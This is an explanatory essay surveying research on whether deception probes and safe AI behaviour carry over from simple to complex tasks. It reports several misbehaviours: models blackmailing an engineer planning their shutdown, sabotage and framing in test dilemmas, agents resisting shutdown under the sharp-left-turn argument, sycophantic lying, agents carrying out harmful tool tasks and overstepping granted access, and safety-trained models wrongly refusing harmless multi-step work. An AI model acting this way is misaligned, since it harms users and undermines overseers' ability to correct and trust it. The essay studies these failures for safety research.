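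The content of a conversation can have a larger effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), researchers replayed prewritten conversations through a Gemma model, including one about consciousness. The probe's readings stayed roughly the same for general factual questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's topic, so that factual answers registered as false. Checking the probe on general knowledge late in the conversation would not have revealed the reversal.

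Probes can also miss particular kinds of lie. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes for five kinds of truth transferred well to one another in Llama-3.3-70B, but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, so a shared direction exists, but training on simpler cases did not find it. Probes transferred substantially better between sycophancy and the other kinds in models that had not yet had chat training, which suggests that further training can make probes transfer less well.

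Sometimes a probe fails only because researchers read the wrong position in the text. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a standard truth probe scored about 0.6, close to chance, on characters who assert false facts. Reading the model's internal values at the end of its turn, instead of at the end of the statement, raised the score to about 0.9.

In longer tasks, even a probe with a very high AUROC may miss many false claims or raise too many false alarms. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that use simulated apps for email, shopping and other everyday tasks, over an average of 16 turns. Another model compared each agent's reports with a record of what it had done. Probes trained on such transcripts detected false claims with an AUROC of 0.979. When set to flag 1% of neutral turns, they caught only 7 of 37 runs that contained false claims. They caught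 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. If false alarms are independent, a rate of 2% per turn would flag about 28% of honest 16-turn runs.

These probes did not have to generalize from simple statements to long tasks, because their training data already included long tasks. They also read the internal values of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts, so the results don't show what happened inside the agents that made the false claims. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence of transfer. Its probes were trained mostly on falsehoods that contradict earlier text, yet they worked on long agent transcripts and generally improved with more training data.

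### Good answers without a shared feature

Developers can also use easy cases to train a model's answers directly. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave models either easy or hard examples with correct answers, then tested them on hard questions. They compared both results with the model's performance without any examples:

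supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

On tests of science, trivia and school maths, easy examples usually gave Llama-2-70B between 70% and 100% of the improvement that hard examples gave. For instance, if a model scores 50% without examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples give 80% of the improvement. This share fell when the examples were much easier than the test. On college science questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples.

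Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples may encourage a model to rely on an internal representation of truth that is the same at every level of difficulty. They did not look inside the model to test this, and a model could answer accurately without such a representation. They could not rule out, for example, that the model had memorized some of the test questions.

Good results from easy supervision don't show that a truth probe will transfer, because a probe works only if the model also represents the truth of easy and hard statements in a similar form. In addition, Hase and colleagues' models weren't trained to give false answers to hard questions, unlike Mallen and colleagues' models, which were trained to do so in Bob's contexts.

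### The lack of reliable examples of deception

To test whether a detector works on hard cases, researchers need hard cases they can label correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such examples of strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. They describe three problems, which also affect simple cases.

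Smith and colleagues think that a quirky model, fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users with a certain name, may do so by reflex rather than to deceive. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to fool its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. Researchers can still use quirky models to test whether a probe can detect the truth when the output is false, but these models probably don't provide examples of strategic deception.

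The model may also be playing a role. One honesty test casts the model as a secret agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether they are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered falsely, but it also described its character's posture and steady gaze, as if writing fiction.

Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. If Gemini believed the prompt, then saying "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie.

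These problems affect the first premise of the argument from simple cases to hard ones. Researchers can check that an adder is right on short sums before asking about long ones, but they may not know whether their simple examples of deception really are deception. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang and colleagues compare reports with records so that they don't have to judge intent, but a probe trained on those labels learns to detect misleading reports whatever their cause.

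Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently show that deception detectors trained on simple cases work on complex ones, though they don't claim the detectors will fail. They add that a detector can generalize only if deception has a consistent internal mechanism, and by default they expect simple kinds of deception to have their own mechanisms. Strategic deception might not have a single mechanism either. Similarly, a chess program can often make the same type of attack without any component that represents it, because each attack emerges separately from its search for good moves.

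### When a general circuit justifies wider trust

Queloz and Beckmann are more optimistic about generalizing from the cases researchers have studied. They argue that how far a finding extends depends on how general the mechanism is. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a description of a pregnant patient. It activated an internal representation of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition that matched her symptoms, and suggested asking about visual disturbances. When researchers suppressed this representation, it instead suggested asking about her appetite, a sign of a different illness. This supports trusting the model on similar cases, but the connections involved are specific to preeclampsia.

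If a circuit carries out a general algorithm that doesn't depend on particular content, there is reason to expect it to work on cases nobody has tested. Queloz and Beckmann's example is the circuit that Llama-3.1-8B uses to add both plain numbers and months, which could be expected to handle untested sums. They add that the model must activate the circuit on the new case and apply it correctly, and that the circuit must control the output.

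Harder cases can violate any of these conditions. Queloz and Beckmann describe a small transformer trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. It almost always produced legal turns on ordinary trips, but did worse when researchers forced detours or made the destination twice as far away as in training. Analysis of its internal values showed that it had an accurate map of the streets, so verifying the map would not have revealed the problem. On the harder trips, the model represented the taxi's position on the map too weakly, noise built up, and it sometimes acted as if the taxi were at the wrong intersection.

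In another of their examples, language models failed to balance parentheses even though reliable mechanisms were active, because unreliable ones outweighed them. Strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

A model may also answer a hard case soundly using a circuit other than the verified one. Queloz and Beckmann use the term "localisation fallacy" for the assumption that only one circuit can be responsible. When the model uses another circuit, someone has to examine that circuit directly.

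This argument is more useful for addition than for truth or deception. Mallen et al. and Poulis et al. found directions from which a probe can read whether a statement is true, but they did not trace the circuits that compute this. A model probably checks a fact about Paris and a three-step calculation in different ways. If both methods store their result in the same form, one probe could read both, even if the model has no general circuit for judging truth. Researchers could test this directly by copying the stored result from a simple factual statement into a calculation and checking whether the model's verdict changes accordingly.

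## Does safe behaviour on simple tasks carry over to complex ones?

Researchers can test a model's behaviour without knowing how it represents truth or deception. They can check that it acts safely on simple tasks and then give it harder ones. But good results on simple tasks may be misleading if the model's abilities carry over to more new situations than its good behaviour does.

### The sharp left turn

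*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) makes the best-known version of this argument. Soares expects some future AI system to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training in them. He calls this change a sharp left turn and predicts that the system will no longer be aligned after it, meaning that it will no longer pursue the aims its developers intended.

His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that led our ancestors to leave more descendants, including hunger and sexual desire. When humans became intelligent enough to understand this, they kept the desires and invented condoms rather than trying to have as many descendants as possible.

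Soares argues that the difference arises because a system can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different problems. Training on enough of them pushes the system towards general problem-solving. Those lessons are useful for almost any goal, and nothing comparable pushes the system towards the goal its developers want. Almost any goal also gives a capable system a reason to avoid being shut down, which works against a trained habit of allowing shutdown.

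Soares predicts that something else will override a mechanism verified on simple tasks when the system faces complex ones. For example, a system might learn in hundreds of video games to let certain characters remove it from play, but still resist shutdown once it can reason about the consequences.

One commenter on the post replied that AI development resembles evolution in some ways and differs in others, and that any solution to alignment will exploit one of the differences. The commenter also asked why a system should learn to pursue goals coherently as early as it learns to solve scientific problems, even if both depend on similar logic. As an analogy, the commenter noted that matter and energy are equivalent, but learning to produce huge amounts of energy did not let people produce huge amounts of matter.

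*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later reply, presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, though its own conclusion is mostly pessimistic. One reason alignment might generalize further is that recognizing a good outcome is often easier than bringing it about. The reply attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy an AI has and how closely people supervise it.

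The behaviour of current models can't settle the dispute. Soares wrote in advance that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, because he expects scores on alignment tests to improve before the sharp left turn. He said he could change his mind if there were a technical understanding of intelligence, or if systems passed certain levels of capability without the turn, but he did not specify the levels. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but, like Soares, remains very worried about future ones.

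Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, distinguishes safe inputs from dangerous ones, where an AI could really succeed in going rogue. Developers can't safely test dangerous inputs, so experiments address the weaker question of whether safe behaviour on simple tasks persists on the more complex tasks that current models can already do.

### What a drop in safe behaviour can mean

Most of these experiments measure behaviour and do not look inside the model. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests when it only has to answer a question, but 40% when it has to plan and carry out a series of actions. There are at least three possible explanations:

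- **A different mechanism has taken over.** The model handles long tasks with a mechanism that safety training never affected.
- **Other mechanisms outweigh the old one.** The model still detects the harm, but whatever drives it to complete the task now has more influence on what it does.
- **The simple test never measured the property.** The model may have refused because of certain words, without assessing harm at all, and the longer tasks don't contain those words.

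The refusal rates are the same under all three explanations, but each calls for a different response. A developer would have to examine the new mechanism in the first case, strengthen the old one in the second, and design a better test in the third.

### Harmful tasks with several steps

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, tested eight models as agents, which act by using tools such as web search. They wrote 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones, and simulated the tools' results to prevent real harm. The tasks had three levels of complexity, based on how many tool calls they required.

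Each agent did the tasks under two conditions. In one, it had to choose its own tools from a set of 53. In the other, the researchers supplied the right tool for every step, and the agent only had to fill in the details, such as what to search for. The table shows how often six of the models refused:

| Model | Harmful tasks, agent chooses tools | Harmful tasks, tools supplied | Harmless tasks, agent chooses tools | Harmless tasks, tools supplied |
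|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.87% | 91.47% | 8.33% | 18.33% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 76.00% | 95.20% | 10.00% | 35.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.47% | 78.13% | 1.67% | 5.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.53% | 63.20% | 3.33% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27.20% | 70.13% | 1.67% | 1.67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.00% | 40.00% | 18.97% | 8.33% |

All eight models refused more harmful tasks when they did not have to choose the tools. Ma and colleagues conclude that planning suppresses a model's safety training. Qwen3-235B-Thinking provides the strongest evidence for this, because it refused far more harmful tasks without refusing more harmless ones. GPT-5-Mini refused more of both, so some of its apparent improvement was general caution.

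Supplying the tools may also have made it more obvious where a task was heading. But when the researchers asked beforehand whether the harmful tasks were potentially harmful, the models put the probability above 99%. This suggests that the models could already recognize the harm but often didn't act on that judgment, which would happen if other mechanisms outweighed it. Alternatively, a model may make this judgment only when asked.

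Adding steps to a task had no consistent effect on how often models refused it. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, refused more of the longest tasks than of the shortest. Ma and colleagues attribute results like this to agents that could not work out a plan and stopped, which the test counted as a refusal. If so, a more capable model could score worse on the same test only because it can finish the tasks. A developer can check for this by measuring how often the model completes harmless tasks of the same length.

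Models with similar refusal rates can also differ in when they refuse. GPT-5 refused 77.87% of harmful tasks and Qwen3-235B-Instruct refused 74.40%, but about three-quarters of GPT-5's refusals came after it had started the task, compared with 3% of Qwen's. A model that judges a task only at the start won't react if the harm becomes clear later. On average, GPT-5 carried out 14% of the harmful steps and Qwen carried out 24%.

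The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B refused far less often than the ordinary version, so training a model to reason at length does not by itself make it safer.

### What refusal rates leave out

A model that only produces text can't delete a file or spend money. An agent can, so it has to stay within the permission its user gave it, and a test of the model's answers in conversation cannot measure whether it will. In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), Li and Zhao propose a broader definition of safe action:

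aligned action = accomplishes what the user wants, **and** stays within the authority the user granted, **and** follows no instructions from an unauthorized source

An agent asked to tidy one folder could use a tool that can change only that folder or one that can change the whole account. A mistake with the second tool could affect files outside the folder. But a test that records only whether the agent refused or complied gives both choices the same score, because the agent completes a harmless request either way.

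Li and Zhao cite earlier experiments in which agents limited themselves to the access they needed on fewer than 15% of ordinary requests, even though nobody was trying to mislead them. Tools with broad access were often easier to use because they needed fewer details from the agent, such as a folder name.

Safety training on single prompts can also cause new problems in longer tasks. In other experiments that Li and Zhao cite, models trained to reject malicious instructions failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless multi-step tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. When a model wrongly refused a step, the software tried again, but the same text triggered another refusal, so the task could time out.

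Li and Zhao conclude that developers cannot train a model to respect limits on its authority, because the model has no access to the permissions the user granted. This is too strong, since a developer can write the permissions into the prompt, then train and test whether the model keeps to them. But their proposal to enforce permissions outside the model has an important advantage, because a separate program that blocks unauthorized actions works the same way whichever internal mechanism produced them. It therefore does not depend on the model using the same mechanism on harder tasks.

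### Are the failures consistent?

If a model fails on complex tasks because it is pursuing the wrong goal, its failures should point in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times and splitting their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. Error-incoherence is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average. Suppose an office asks three agents to order 10 boxes of paper, and each agent makes four attempts:

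| Boxes ordered | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |

The agent that always orders 14 boxes behaves as if it had the wrong target, while the one that orders 6 or 14 makes equally large errors but doesn't consistently order too many or too few.

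Hägele and colleagues used versions of this measure for multiple-choice questions and for code that must pass a set of tests. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Harder questions tend to require more reasoning, so difficulty could have explained the result. The researchers therefore split attempts at the same question or coding task into those longer than the median and those shorter. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

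The effect of model size depended on the experiment. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, transformers learned to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Larger transformers got closer to the minimum, but their bias fell faster than their variance.

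A model can therefore become both more accurate and more incoherent. If its bias² falls from 8 to 2 and its variance from 8 to 4, its total error drops from 16 to 6, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

Averaging several attempts at a question reduces the variance. With o4-mini, the variance fell roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Averaging works for multiple-choice questions but not for actions an agent can't undo, such as sending a payment.

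Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal. Their results are evidence against the idea that longer tasks generally reveal a stable hidden goal in the models they tested. But most of the tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers did not think training had given the models the wrong objective for these tasks. If it had, they worry that consistent errors (bias) would dominate. Open-ended safety questions had no single right answer, so the researchers could measure only how much the models' answers varied. The results also do not refute Soares's prediction, which concerns much more capable systems.

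The study did not examine the mechanisms behind the errors. A model could reuse one mechanism throughout a long task, with results varying more as random mistakes accumulate, or it could mix several mechanisms whose balance differs between attempts. *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, offers a guess that is something like the second possibility: a tangle of context-dependent mechanisms drives current models. If so, it would be misleading to say that they have stable preferences.

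### Training that carries over and training that doesn't

Developers can try to train models not to fail on complex tasks. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried this after its Claude 4 models behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model that learns an engineer plans to shut it down has the chance to blackmail him.

Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tool use. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this was enough for a chatbot but not for an agent. They think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, including from science fiction, when it met a situation its safety training did not cover. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in one of the scenarios had a name other than Claude, so its safe behaviour apparently depended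 partly on a cue irrelevant to the ethics of the situation.

They then trained Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in dilemmas like those in the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
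| An AI behaves well in such dilemmas and discusses its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice examples were the least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI used no tools. Training on them gave the same result as training on the largest set of test-like examples, with about 1/28 as much text. The resulting model also did best overall on a broader automated audit, whereas training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits.

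A similar difference appeared in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations far from its training examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is less informative than the experiments. But it illustrates the risk that training on cases that resemble a test will improve the score while making the test less useful for detecting the underlying problem.

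Kutasov and colleagues think the advice examples worked because they taught the model why some actions are better than others. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so having the AI give advice was not enough by itself, and the improvement came mostly from the quality of the answers.

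This would make sense if the better answers strengthened a general mechanism for ethical reasoning that the model used both when giving advice and when acting, but the researchers did not look for such a mechanism. They compared many sets of examples by their effect on the same dilemmas, so the broader audit is better evidence than the dilemma results that the improvement was general.

The effects of two other methods also carried over. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The benefits of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmless behaviour.

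The researchers also added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety conversations. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster than it did with the plain conversations. Part of the gap between chatbots and agents may therefore come from an unfamiliar format rather than from the difficulty of acting over many steps.

These experiments show that safety training can transfer to a different kind of situation. That result is encouraging for harder tasks but isn't a direct test of them. None of the experiments raised the difficulty of a dilemma in stages, so they can't show how complex a task has to be before good behaviour breaks down.

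The examples used in alignment training do not fully determine what a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on documents about the principles the models should follow, then gave them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which principles the earlier documents described.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide more evidence that transfer is possible. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, they had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents could measure their progress because all ten problems already had public benchmarks. Measuring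 progress is much harder for a failure that appears only in long tasks no one can reliably grade.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training at Anthropic often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The successful experiments are consistent with this because they report the best of many methods.

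Lindsey also warns that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, which makes failures harder to catch by reading their text. His team now works more on monitoring models' internal values and tracing the causes of particular incidents. If researchers can identify the mechanism behind a model's safe behaviour on simple tasks, these methods could show whether it was inactive during a failure or active but overridden.
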